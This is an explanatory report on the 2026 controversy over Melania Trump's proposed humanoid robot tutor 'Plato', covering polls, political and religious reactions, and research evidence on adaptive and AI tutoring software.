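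American teachers disliked the idea of robots in the classroom well before today's AI existed. Education Week (2020) reported that 84% of teachers in its survey disagreed that learning would probably improve if more teachers had AI-powered robots as assistants, and more than 90% doubted that pupils would learn more if such robots replaced chronically low-performing teachers. Teachers in 2020 could only picture much less capable robots, so these figures are better evidence of their attitudes at the time than of how well a good robot would teach.

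More recent polls cover AI in general, and they show that teachers are wary of it even though most of them use it. Ipsos surveyed 545 teachers for the broadcaster NPR in April and May 2026. Forty per cent said that AI's effect on education had been negative, 9% that it had been positive, and 49% that it had been mixed. High-school teachers were more negative than elementary teachers. Of all the teachers surveyed, 54% used AI at least one day a week for planning or administration, but only 23% did so during lessons. For its *Spring Teacher Survey*, EdChoice (2026), a group that campaigns for school choice, polled 1,031 teachers online in early April, within days of the first lady's Fox News article. A majority (55%) opposed AI in the classroom but 84% supported laptops, so a general dislike of technology can't explain the opposition to AI.

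Parents' answers depend heavily on the question:

| Pollster | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Parents Union (2026) | 1,527 parents of public-school pupils, May–June 2026 | 74% say their child's school uses computers about the right amount; 75% want a daily limit on screen time |
| Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* | 2,000 parents, July 2026 | 75% support a pause in introducing AI into schools; 25% oppose it |
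| My School Choice's *Most Parents Support AI in Schools, But How It’s Used Matters* | Parents | 19% want schools to use little or no AI; 42% name personalised learning as the best argument for it |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A parent can be content with current screen time and still want a limit to keep it there. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, asked about a pause, and its figures add up to 100%, so parents apparently could not answer "undecided". Some parents who back a pause may welcome AI later, under rules. Republicans supported the pause by three to one, so hostility to the Trumps does not fully explain the opposition. *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools*, from the Century Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, likewise found that 80% of Republican voters and 76% of Democrats wanted government rules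 for classroom technology.

Some less noticed poll answers matter more for a tutor at home. When the National Parents Union asked parents what the law should require of AI chatbots that children use, 83% wanted to be able to see their child's conversations, and 90% wanted an alert if the child discussed something harmful or illegal. A year earlier, Prothero (2025) reported in *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds* that nearly seven in ten parents opposed giving AI software access to pupils' grades and assessment data. Plato would need a similar record to adapt to a child's prior knowledge, even if it built the record itself by asking questions. Parents do want more tutoring, which Plato is supposed to provide. In the National Parents Union's poll, 85% called it a good use of public money, though the question didn't specify whether the tutor would be a person or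 a machine.

### The first lady's answer

Melania Trump first replied on 27 March, in a post on X that East Wing Magazine quoted at length. She repeated the benefits she had claimed for Plato but now attributed them to "using AI as a tool". She cited the 2,700 schools that had joined an AI workshop on Zoom in January as evidence that teachers were embracing the technology. Their attendance suggests some interest, but it doesn't show that anyone consulted those teachers about robots.

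Trump answered at greater length in her Fox News article of 4 April, where she denied that AI was meant to replace teachers with humanoids. She wrote that teachers "will remain the foundation of education" and told "naysayers" to stop "fearmongering about robots", though she had brought a robot to her own summit. The article doesn't mention Plato, and she neither withdrew nor defended the idea.

The article's best argument is about fairness. She wrote that wealthy families have always been able to pay for tutors, and that AI could give every child personal help with a difficult subject at any hour. In Fortune, Weingarten instead proposed smaller classes, more counsellors and well-prepared teachers, which would help during the school day but wouldn't give a child someone to turn to for homework help in the evening. The fairness argument is much stronger for software than for humanoids, which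 wealthy families would presumably get first.

Her account of what teachers would do is vaguer. She wrote that as their "roles evolve", AI would give them up-to-date information, tools for personalised instruction and more time for "critical thinking, creativity and mentorship". She may have meant only that teachers would spend less time on paperwork. But if AI explained fractions while teachers mentored students, teachers would keep their jobs but do much less of the teaching, which the unions would be unlikely to accept as an answer.

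She also opposed restrictions outright, saying, "We are not protecting our children if America limits access to AI in education." Seven weeks later, Weingarten called for keeping elementary pupils from using AI. Assurances that teachers will not be replaced do not address this disagreement.

### What the education secretary said

Linda McMahon, the education secretary, already advocated AI in schools. She told Axios that AI was a useful tool for engaging students (*Linda McMahon bets on AI as agency shrinks*, 2025). Her favourite example is Alpha School in Austin, Texas, where pupils spend the first two hours of the day at computers with headphones on while adults watch their progress. In March 2026 she said on Fox Business that such schools are "not replacing teachers". Salon (2026) called this claim dishonest, noting that the school refers to its adults as "guides" and citing internal documents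 leaked to the news site 404 Media.

On 24 July McMahon went further than the first lady had. According to Newsmax's *AI Should Help, Not Replace Teachers* (2026), she said schools should embrace experiments with humanoid AI teaching assistants, so long as they had safeguards and did not replace educators. The unions had been wrong in March about where Plato would teach, but by July their worry about schools had a firmer basis, because these humanoids would work in classrooms.

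A month later, McMahon was more cautious. In a CNN interview on 23 August, Dana Bash asked her whether pupils were becoming "guinea pigs for chatbots". McMahon conceded that "there aren't a lot of metrics available now", according to Salon's *Are kids “guinea pigs for chatbots”?*, but said Alpha School's method was "working wonderfully". Alpha is an expensive private school, so its pupils' success may owe much to their families. Grabien's *Sec. Linda McMahon on AI* also records her saying that schools should introduce AI slowly and remove it if results do not improve. That rule is sensible if someone measures the results, but her department has lost many of the staff who could do so.

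The next day McMahon told reporters at the White House that "AI cannot replace a teacher in the classroom" but can act as an individual tutor, helping children who have fallen behind and giving harder work to those who excel. The news agency IANS also quotes her as saying that the administration hadn't "really talked about regulating", although AI "has to have guardrails". Weingarten also calls for guardrails, by which she means enforceable rules. McMahon has not said what her guardrails would be.

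### Does this settle the dispute?

The first lady and the education secretary have both answered the AFT's literal charge by saying publicly that robots should not replace teachers. Officials who bought a robot for the school district of Salamanca, New York, have said the same, and one told Education Week (2026) that a robot could not possibly replace a human in a school. Weingarten's Fortune article appeared a month after the first lady's denial and doesn't mention it. Weingarten was entitled to disbelieve the denial, but she should have told her readers why.

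Many teachers evidently disbelieved it or never heard of it. *If Robots Replaced Teachers*, from the humour site Bored Teachers, took the Fox News article itself to mean that AI would be better for students than actual teachers. Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Pringle was still rejecting the first lady's "false claims" about robot teachers at a press conference with Senator Bernie Sanders.

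Teachers still have some reason to be uneasy, because statements of intent don't bind the states and districts that employ them and set class sizes. A district short of money could buy tutoring software, leave vacancies unfilled and give each remaining teacher 35 pupils instead of 25, without replacing any particular teacher. McMahon says that AI cannot replace a teacher, and she may be right about what children would lose, but a school board could still try. In these statements, neither woman proposed a condition on federal grants forbidding schools to use AI purchases as a reason to cut teaching posts, which would reassure teachers more than another denial.

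Even a robot tutor used only at home could take over some of a teacher's work. The National Parents Union found that 51% of parents expected budget cuts at their child's school in the coming year. When it asked parents which cut they would choose if their district had to make one, only 6% picked fewer teachers and larger classes. The most popular choice, at 31%, was a four-day school week, which would leave children needing something to do at home on the fifth day.

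## What did commentators and politicians say?

Opinion on Plato did not divide neatly by party. The New American, a far-right magazine with ties to the John Birch Society, shared Pringle's complaint about the technology billionaires on President Trump's advisory panel. Its article *Melania Trump Introduces AI Humanoid; Says Robots Should Teach Kids* called the appointees "Big Tech oligarchs". Some conservatives defended the first lady against the unions and against critics on their own side.

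### Should the country pay teachers instead?

Two days after the speech, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wrote on social media, "Call me a radical, but NO," according to Common Dreams (2026). He said the country should not replace teachers with robots, but should attract the best people to teaching and pay them decently. The office of California Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat and likely presidential candidate, also rejected robot teachers.

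The first half of Sanders's reply objects to replacing teachers, which Melania Trump had not proposed. The second half, about teachers' low pay, applies with or without robots. The two issues would be connected if robots and salaries competed for the same money, but nobody has budgeted any for Plato, and a family that bought one would not be taking money from a school's payroll. Legislators may still see less reason to raise teachers' pay if they believe that a machine at home does part of the teaching.

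In April, the first lady wrote that AI would give poorer children the help that rich families buy. *Humanoid Educators Will Widen Inequality*, an opinion article in The Fulcrum, predicts the opposite. It concedes that a tireless, multilingual educator "could expand access in meaningful ways" but expects the risks to outweigh this benefit. Either prediction could come true. A free tutor for a child who has none would narrow the gap between rich and poor children, but a robot would probably widen it if it filled a poor school's vacancy for a maths teacher while richer schools still had human ones.

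### Can a machine teach a child to think?

In Salon's *Why MAGA fears human teachers*, Amanda Marcotte argued that the right distrusts public schools because children who learn empathy, curiosity and critical thinking may go on to question authority. She wrote that conservatives also know a modern economy needs people who can read and calculate. In her account, they have therefore long wanted a way to teach children basic skills without a teacher who might pass on those other qualities, and AI seems to provide one.

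In her speech, Melania Trump promised "deeper critical thinking and independent reasoning abilities", which is hard to reconcile with Marcotte's theory that the right wants to keep these abilities from children. Marcotte answers that Republicans are being "stealthy" because they could not admit their real aim. But she could also have cited the speech if it had left critical thinking out, so its wording can't count as evidence for her theory. She also calls Plato "a GOP proposal", even though many conservatives attacked it.

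Marcotte cites Rebecca Onion of Slate for the claim that the first lady "explicitly dangled" the prospect of homeschooling. The speech never mentions homeschooling, but the inference is fair, because a robot that taught literature, science and mathematics at home would make homeschooling easier.

Marcotte's argument about teaching is stronger than her argument about motives, although her own version of it is weak. She writes that machines can't reason critically and so are unlikely to teach critical reasoning. But current AI models can analyse a document and find the gap in an argument, and even a workbook of logic puzzles, which can't think, can help a child to reason. Maeve Adams, who directs first-year composition at Lehman College in New York, gave Marcotte a better argument. Students learn critical thinking in order to persuade other people, she said, and they don't feel answerable to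 a machine that has no needs or feelings. This would be true even if the machine reasoned perfectly. But it applies only to a child who writes for nobody else, and not to a fifteen-year-old who tries out an essay on Plato with the machine on Sunday and has to defend it in front of 25 people in class on Monday.

The National Association of Scholars, a conservative group of academics, reached much the same view from the other side of politics. Minding the Campus' *Melania Trump Presents AI-Powered Educators at White House Summit* (2026) reprints part of the association's article of 31 March, under a line about "the erosion of the human foundations of learning". The association says that one in five high-school students already uses AI for emotional or even romantic engagement. It quotes the writers Jared Gould and Lilla Nóra Kiss, who argue that every hour with an undemanding AI companion is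 an hour not spent learning to get on with people.

Melania Trump predicted the reverse, that children would finish their work sooner and have more time for friends. Which prediction is right would depend largely on how much the child liked Plato. A ten-year-old would leave a dull tutor as soon as the work was done, but might stay with one that was endlessly patient and sensitive to the child's moods. Trump praised Plato for these qualities, but they make her prediction less likely to come true.

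The association also argues that human knowledge grows out of perception, memory and values, whereas AI has only statistical patterns. That may be true, but Melania Trump's claim was about what the child would learn, which this argument doesn't address.

Finally, the association, like Weingarten, cites national test scores that fell as screens spread through classrooms, and the same caution applies. It adds that students who use little or no classroom technology usually score highest. But schools may give more software to pupils who are already behind, which would make the software look harmful even if it helped. According to the article, pupils can improve inside a learning game without doing better on an ordinary test. This narrower claim is more relevant to Plato, and researchers can check it.

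Marcotte also points out in Salon that children who stayed at home during the pandemic fell behind in maths and reading as well as in social skills, implying that academic and social learning are linked. But those children also missed their normal lessons, which is enough to explain why they fell behind in maths.

In *Melania and the PlatoBot*, the education blogger Joanne Jacobs cited a New York Times report that children in one study were less anxious when they read to a robot than to a human teacher. She added that reading to a dog also relieves anxiety. If so, children may simply benefit from a listener who doesn't judge them.

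### Religious objections

Several religious critics objected more to the robot's human shape than to its lessons. Lance Cashion, a pastor in Fort Worth, Texas, criticized Melania Trump's statement that the future of AI is "personified" in The Center Square. He said that, according to Genesis, only human beings are made in the image of God, and that giving machines human qualities distorts people's understanding of God and of themselves. He also accused the White House of advancing transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Nothing in the speech supports that charge, since the robot teacher, Plato, would not alter children's bodies.

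His objection to the robot's humanoid shape is more interesting because it would not apply to a tutor on a tablet. Melania Trump could meet it by giving up the robot's body, and the educational side of her idea would lose little.

In a post quoted by The New American, the AI commentator Joe Allen mocked conservatives for trying to "own the libs" by "feeding your kids to Moloch", the god to whom parents in the Bible sacrificed their children. He added, without giving a source, that digital technology had already made half of these children functionally illiterate.

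### The case for the robot

Kali Fontanilla prefers a robot to an activist teacher for political reasons, but she also makes a practical argument. In Capital Research Center's *Why a humanoid teacher is still less scary than an activist teacher*, she points out that teachers already try to fit lessons to each pupil, which they call differentiation, but that this is often impossible in a packed classroom. A class of thirty ten-year-olds, for example, might include some who are still unsure of their times tables and others who are ready for algebra.

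But a single robot in that room would have the same difficulty as the teacher, because it could hold only one conversation at a time. Giving each child a tutor would solve this. A school might do that with tablets, but thirty humanoids would cost $750,000 at Fontanilla's price of about $25,000 each. She also says that a robot is much cheaper than a teacher, but she said earlier that it would free teachers to teach, and a school that keeps its teachers saves nothing on their salaries.

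Her political argument works only if the robot is "a politically neutral machine". The company would have to decide what Plato tells a child who asks whether the United States was right to bomb Hiroshima, and no answer, including a refusal, would strike every parent as neutral. The National Association of Scholars does not support her on this point, since its article quotes the conservative magazine City Journal as saying that AI "carries its own ideological baggage". Her evidence of activism by teachers relies on individual cases, which can show that it happens but not how often. In one, a California mother sued a school district because staff had treated her 11-year-old daughter as a boy without the mother's consent.

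Fontanilla is a reluctant defender. She calls the idea of robots in classrooms "creepy" and mentions a lawsuit in which Figure's former head of product safety alleged that the company fired him after he warned that its robots could break a bone.

Curmudgucation's *More Edu-AI-Robot Ideas* (2026) quotes Dale Chu of the Fordham Institute, an education think tank that favours school choice. Chu doubted that schools would use robot teachers "so long as human teachers are available", but thought robots could plausibly fill support jobs that are badly paid and hard to staff. His examples of support staff were cafeteria workers, bus drivers, custodians and playground monitors. He warned that if schools applied the same logic too widely, it could lead to "a gradual hollowing out of human institutions".

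The blog Curmudgucation replies with the good point that a robot able to sense a fight brewing at a cafeteria table could do far more important work than watching the cafeteria. Low pay makes these jobs look simple, but a playground monitor has to read children's faces much as a teacher does. Curmudgucation also suggests paying people enough to take the jobs, an option Chu passed over. The National Association of Scholars jokingly suggested giving robots the work of school and university administrators.

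In *Social Conservatives Should Have Melania's Back on AI*, Paul Steidler of the Lexington Institute, a Virginia think tank, addressed conservatives who were staying out of the argument or raising fears he considered excessive. He argued that Melania Trump had earned their trust by helping to pass the Take It Down Act, and that if they didn't support her, the teachers' unions would control how schools use AI. He also accused Weingarten of distorting the event, which was partly fair.

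The argument from trust is weaker. Her work on the Act shows that she takes seriously the danger that publishing sexual images poses to children, but she could still be wrong about robots. Someone worried about fake images of children might also ask what happens to the recordings from a robot that watches a child every evening.

Steidler says that robots can supplement teachers, "especially at home and in tutoring environments", which is close to what the first lady described. He adds that a robot is better than an incompetent teacher or no assistant at all. A robot may well be better than no assistant, since many children have nobody to help them. But comparing it with an incompetent teacher assumes that the robot teaches well, and some robots will teach badly.

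### The school in Arizona

Steidler supports his case with one example. He writes that children's "fascination and fondness" for a robot that assists teachers helped to raise performance dramatically at an Arizona school, which he does not name. The school is almost certainly Our Lady of Perpetual Help in Glendale, a Catholic school with about 300 pupils, because he had praised it in similar terms in an earlier column, Townhall's *AI*. In that column he wrote that the school's performance improved dramatically after the pastor brought in two robots and AI, and that it now has a waiting list. He gave no figures in either article, and his explanation for the improvement changed from the robots and AI together to the children's affection for one robot.

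The fullest account of the school is National Catholic Register's *How One Catholic School Is Teaching Kids to Use AI*. It also says that the school used to underperform and is now thriving, but it attributes the change to a restructured curriculum, the use of AI, and the efforts of the pastor, Father Ernesto Reynoso, a former semiconductor engineer. The school's two robots are a mechanical dog that does backflips and an android called Ben Ben that gives high-fives. The article calls them the "newest additions" to the school and doesn't describe either helping with a lesson. José Luis Gutiérrez, the parish's operations manager, said that they show children that AI is not human and is nothing to be afraid of.

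Much else had changed at the school, and any of it could raise results. According to The Catholic Sun's *OLPH Glendale celebrates opening of historic new building* (2023), the school opened an $8 million, 10,000-square-foot building in September 2023 after four years of planning. The building has science and technology laboratories, and pupils can learn to program from sixth grade. OLPH Glendale's web page *Why OLPH?* advertises small classes, small groups that rotate through reading, science and maths, and teachers trained in blended learning, which mixes software with ordinary teaching.

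None of these accounts gives a test score, so even the size of the improvement is unknown. The waiting list shows that parents like the school, but the reason might be its laboratories or religious teaching. To support Steidler's claim, the school would need to publish scores from before and after Ben Ben arrived, preferably beside those of similar schools without a robot. In his earlier column, Steidler quoted a pupil who said AI had helped her to understand concepts and to "brainstorm stuff", but she didn't mention a robot.

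### The name "Plato"

Satirists mocked the proposal. In March The Atlantic published "A Day in Class With Plato, the Melania Trump–Mandated Robot Teacher", a title that moves the robot into a school and makes it compulsory. Bored Teachers predicted that pupils would destroy the machine. It also asked whether Plato, which is supposed to understand feelings, would call the nurse or laugh when a boy who had been leaning back in his chair all day finally tipped over.

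Religion News Service's *Melania's robotic 'modest proposal'* (2026) cites *Gulliver's Travels*, Jonathan Swift's 1726 satire, in which an inventor has put his whole vocabulary into a machine that produces random sentences. He boasts that the machine would let even the most ignorant person write books of philosophy without any study. The column calls the machine a large language model for its time. It wrongly calls Figure 03 a prototype of Plato, and it mentions "the real Plato" only to suppose that he would have approved of reading Swift.

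She gave no reason for the name, but in the next sentence she said that access to classical studies is now "instantaneous". The UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper in San Diego, objected to this emphasis on speed, arguing that education means learning to make sense of a problem "without being given an immediate solution".

In Plato's dialogues, his teacher Socrates mostly asks questions. In the *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, then asks an enslaved boy how to make one with twice the area, eight square feet. The boy doubles the sides, which gives sixteen square feet. He tries three-foot sides and gets nine. Then he admits that he doesn't know, and Socrates treats this as progress because the boy now wants to find out. More questions lead him to build the new square on the diagonal of the old one. A machine with instant access to everything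 could have told him the answer at the start, but he would have missed discovering that he didn't know, which Socrates valued.

Designers could have a robot teacher ask questions and withhold the solution, and Melania Trump said nothing that rules this out. They would have to resist pressure from children who have homework due in the morning and just want the answer.

Plato's *Phaedrus* contains a warning about an earlier technology, writing. Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who offers writing to a king as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king replies that people who rely on writing will stop using their memories and will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a written text looks intelligent, but it gives the same words back to anyone who questions it and can't adapt to different readers.

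The second complaint largely doesn't apply to an AI tutor, which can answer questions and explain a point differently to each child. The king's complaint applies more to an AI tutor than to books, because a pupil who can get a finished argument on request may not practise making one. The *Phaedrus* also offers some support for the first lady's proposal. According to course notes from UNC Charlotte, Plato seems to find a place for rhetoric in this dialogue, though he has nothing good to say about it in the *Gorgias*. Socrates accepts rhetoric from a speaker who understands each listener's soul and chooses words to suit it, which is similar to a tutor adapting to each student.

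## Does teaching software that adapts to each pupil improve learning?

Teaching software that adapts to each pupil usually improves learning by a modest amount, as long as pupils use it and it doesn't do their work for them. In most of the recent school trials, the gain was about a quarter of a standard deviation (SD) or less, and pupils who used one chatbot did worse than those who used textbooks. These results concern adapting to pace and prior knowledge, so they don't show whether software can adapt to a child's feelings, as Melania Trump said the robot teacher Plato would.

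### How software adapts to a pupil

The classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. It treats each skill, such as adding fractions, as something a pupil either has or hasn't mastered. Software can't observe mastery directly, so it keeps an estimate of how probable mastery is and revises that estimate after every answer. Besides a starting estimate, it needs three numbers, which *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) defines roughly as follows:

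- the slip rate, the chance that a pupil who has mastered the skill still gets a problem wrong;
- the guess rate, the chance that a pupil who hasn't mastered it gets a problem right;
- the learning rate, the chance that a pupil who hasn't mastered it does so by working on one problem.

Suppose the software estimates a 0.40 chance that a girl has mastered fractions, with a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. Of 100 pupils with the same estimate, 40 have mastered fractions, and 36 of them answer the next problem correctly while 4 slip. Of the other 60, 12 guess correctly and 48 get it wrong. Pupils who have mastered fractions therefore give 36 of the 48 right answers and 4 of the 52 wrong ones. Before the learning rate is applied, a right answer raises the girl's estimate to 36/48, or 0.75, and a wrong answer lowers it to 4/52, or 0.08.

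The software then allows for what she may have learned from the problem itself, by adding 15% of the distance that remains to 1. The 0.75 becomes 0.79, and the 0.08 becomes 0.22. If L is the current estimate, S the slip rate, G the guess rate and T the learning rate, the equations in *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) amount to this:

- after a right answer, L becomes L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G];
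- after a wrong answer, L becomes LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)];
- after either, the learning step adds (1 − L)T to the new value of L.

The software also uses the estimate to decide when each pupil moves on, so pupils don't have to wait for each other. If the designers set the threshold at 0.95, the girl reaches it with a second right answer. A boy who also starts at 0.40 but gets the first problem wrong then needs three right answers, which raise his estimate to 0.62, 0.90 and 0.98.

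The standard method assumes that pupils never forget a skill and that mastering one skill has no effect on another, as *Sparse Binary Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing* (2025) points out. A child who mastered fractions in May but had forgotten them by September would start the new term with an estimate that is too high. Some versions, such as the one in *StanBKT* (2026), add a rate of forgetting. The standard method also uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so a typing error counts the same as a complete misunderstanding.

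A tutor built on a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, has nearly the opposite strengths. It can read a pupil's working, answer a question however the pupil phrases it, and try another explanation if the first one fails. But it keeps no estimate of what the pupil has mastered unless its designers add one. Most such tutors also wait for the pupil to ask something (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*), and a pupil who is lost often doesn't know what to ask. Plato would probably need to combine both methods to adapt to prior knowledge as the speech promised.

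### The "two sigma" claim

Knowledge tracing resembles an older idea, mastery learning, in which pupils move on only when they have mastered the current unit. *pyBKT* (2021) traces this resemblance to Benjamin Bloom, an American educational psychologist. Bloom's work also inspired much of today's hope for AI tutors. In 1984 he reported that pupils with their own human tutor outperformed conventionally taught pupils by about two standard deviations, or "two sigma", sigma being the symbol for standard deviation. That would put the average tutored pupil ahead of about 98% of a conventionally taught class. Bloom challenged researchers to find an affordable way to teach groups just as effectively.

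The figure came mainly from small experiments by two doctoral students, and later reviews found much smaller effects. In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn estimated the effect of human tutoring at 0.79 SD and of the better tutoring software at 0.76 SD. A 2016 review by James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher found a median effect of 0.66 SD for tutoring software, with far smaller gains on standardised tests than on tests written for the course. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a newer estimate of only 0.29 SD for structured human tutoring programmes.

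So Bloom's two sigma is a poor benchmark for software or anything else in education. Contractor and Reyes also cite a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes. Compared with that median, 0.2 SD from a cheap program would be a good result, even though it would move an average pupil up only about eight places in a year group of 100.

### Trials of AI tutors

The most striking result comes from Harvard, where 194 physics students learned one topic from an AI tutor in their rooms and another in class. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, report a median score of 2.75 before the lessons, 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class. The gain was 1.75 points with the tutor and 0.75 in class, which is the basis for their claim that students learned more than twice as much from the tutor. They estimate the effect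 at 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together and the lecturer responded, which usually teaches more than a plain lecture.

But the students took the test straight after each lesson, so the results can't show what they remembered at the end of term. They also didn't work entirely alone. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* reports that the researchers scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom. In the same article, written by Jill Barshay for The Hechinger Report, Kestin said that AI was not yet good at anything that required knowing a lot about a person, such as what a student had already learned in class. The Harvard tutor's advantage presumably came from instant feedback and from letting students set their own pace.

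*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Turkey that divided secondary-school pupils into three groups for maths practice. One group had textbooks and notes, another a standard chatbot, and the third a version with instructions from teachers to give hints and hold back the answer. During practice, the standard chatbot raised grades by 48% and the version that gave hints raised them by 127%. In a later exam taken without help, pupils who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had used the version that gave hints scored about the same as the textbook group.

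The standard chatbot harmed learning because most pupils asked it for the answer and copied it down, according to the chat logs in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026). They did so even though it was right only 51% of the time. Current models rarely get school maths wrong, but a pupil learns no more from copying a correct answer than a wrong one. The guarded version's 127% gain in practice led to no improvement in the exam. A parent who saw a list of exercises completed with Plato could easily be impressed even if the child had learned nothing.

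Other school trials had better results, usually with adults present. In Nigeria, pupils used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to learn English after school. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) conclude in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* that such tutoring can transform education in poor countries if schools use it properly. Teachers, whom ICTworks called "orchestra conductors", started each session with a suggested prompt and helped pupils continue from there. The gain therefore came from the chatbot, the teachers and the extra hours of English combined.

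*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a British study with even closer supervision. Pupils who got a maths question wrong received a written hint, an online chat with a human tutor, or a chat with Google's LearnLM model in which a human tutor checked every message before sending it. On the first question of the next topic, 56.2% of pupils answered correctly after hints, 60.7% after human tutoring and 66.2% after supervised AI tutoring. The plausible range for the difference between AI and human tutoring runs from 1.4 points in the humans' favour to 12.4 points in the AI's, so it is safer to call them about equal.

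The tutors left about three-quarters of LearnLM's messages unchanged and found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. They most often changed a message to fix the pacing, because LearnLM kept asking thoughtful questions after the pupil had understood and wanted to leave. Software can easily measure how long a child takes over a sum, but here a person had to notice when the child had had enough. LearnLM also had no record of earlier sessions, so it couldn't welcome back a pupil who had come for a third time.

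The larger trials of 2026 found smaller or more uneven gains. In Sierra Leone, pupils who used the Guided Learning mode of Google's Gemini improved in maths, but those who were already strongest gained most (The Context, *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT*, 2026). In Tennessee, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in remedial maths sessions for two years. Some used exercises from Khan Academy, a free teaching website, and its AI tutor Khanmigo, which coaches pupils without giving them the answers. They gained a little, but no more than pupils elsewhere had gained from Khan Academy without AI.

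*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports on lecturers who designed their own AI tools, ranging from practice tutors to simulated business meetings. Students did better in supervised exams without AI. The researchers attribute this to leaving the design to lecturers, an approach close to Randi Weingarten's demand that teachers be in charge. But the trial didn't compare those tools with a standard tutor in similar classes, so this explanation is untested.

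| Trial | Who took part | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | 194 Harvard students | Active class | Two lessons | 0.73 to 1.3 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 pupils, Turkey | Textbooks and notes | Four 90-minute sessions | Exam grades 17% lower with standard chatbot; no difference with guarded one |
| De Simone and colleagues | First-year senior secondary pupils, Nigeria | Pupils outside the programme | Six weeks | 0.23 SD in English; 0.31 on a wider test that included digital skills |
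| The LearnLM team | 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, UK | Human tutors; written hints | May to June 2025 | 5.5 points above human tutors and 10 above hints on the next topic |
| The Context (DeepMind's trial) | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools, Sierra Leone | Pupils without the tutor | Eight weeks | 0.26 SD |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Pupils in 18 middle schools, Tennessee | Pupils without the tutor | Two years | 0.06 to 0.08 SD per school year |
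| Li and colleagues | 7,200 students at 19 universities | Classes that adopted AI a term later | Full terms, 2025 to 2026 | 0.26 to 0.32 SD |

The longest school trial has the smallest gain in standard deviations (SD), and the shortest trial overall, at Harvard, has the largest. This may be partly chance, but effects in education tend to shrink as a programme grows and its novelty wears off. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 studies of generative AI and found an average effect of 0.19 SD, with a plausible range from 0.08 to 0.29.

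AI can also match good human teaching when the learner wants to learn. *StudentBench* (2026) tested 2,383 people on questions from the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools, and found AI tutoring statistically equivalent to expert human tutoring. One AI tutor cost about half a cent for each percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human. People preparing for graduate school are very different from reluctant nine-year-olds, but the lower cost supports Melania Trump's fairness argument, at least for software.

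### Does the adapting itself help?

Most of these trials compare pupils who had an AI tutor with pupils who didn't, so they can't show whether the tutor worked because it adapted or because it gave pupils extra practice and quick answers. In a fair test of adaptation, every pupil would use the same tutor, but it would adapt for only half of them.

Chung and colleagues tested this in a five-month Python programming course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the pupils had the same lessons and chatbot. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

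The algorithm does much more than knowledge tracing, which would have failed here because beginners almost never write a working program at the first attempt. It describes each pupil by three numbers: performance at the start of a topic, the highest level the pupil could reach with practice, and the speed of learning. It assigns a probability to each of many possible combinations of these numbers. After every problem, a language model reads the pupil's chat and code changes and judges how many attempts were serious, and this judgement is used to update the probabilities. The algorithm then simulates many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, picks the one with the best predicted outcome, and gives the pupil the first problem in it.

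Among the 770 pupils included in the analysis, those taught in the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without computers. Beginners gained 0.22 SD, while pupils who already knew some Python gained practically nothing. The researchers equate the average gain to six to nine months of schooling. That conversion assumes that a year of school adds 0.20 to 0.30 SD, which may not hold for a first programming course, so the 0.15 SD figure is a better guide.

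This is the best evidence for the central claim about Plato. Fitting the work to what a pupil knows helps, beyond any benefit from a chatbot, and in Taipei it helped those who knew least. In Sierra Leone the strongest pupils gained most, perhaps because a tutor that relies on conversation works better for children who know what to ask. If so, Plato would need to be good at choosing problems as well as at conversation, or it could widen the gap that the first lady hopes to close.

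Older comparisons are less encouraging, but they are also much weaker evidence. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* found four studies in high-school physics that compared adaptive with non-adaptive software, and three of them found no significant difference. In one of the three, 37 pupils used the adaptive version and 35 used the other for a single class period, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. The study that found a difference had 292 pupils and lasted a month.

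The mastery rule also doesn't guarantee lasting knowledge. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), pupils practised maths until they got three problems right in a row. More pupils reached that target under the rule, but it did not by itself improve their scores on a later test. The most promising later scores came when an AI tutor intervened during the mastery exercise, but those gains were only marginally statistically significant.

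### Would children become better at critical thinking?

Very few studies have measured whether AI tutors improve critical thinking and independent reasoning, as Melania Trump predicted they would. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, reviewed research on tutors built on language models and found especially little on transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to a new kind of problem.

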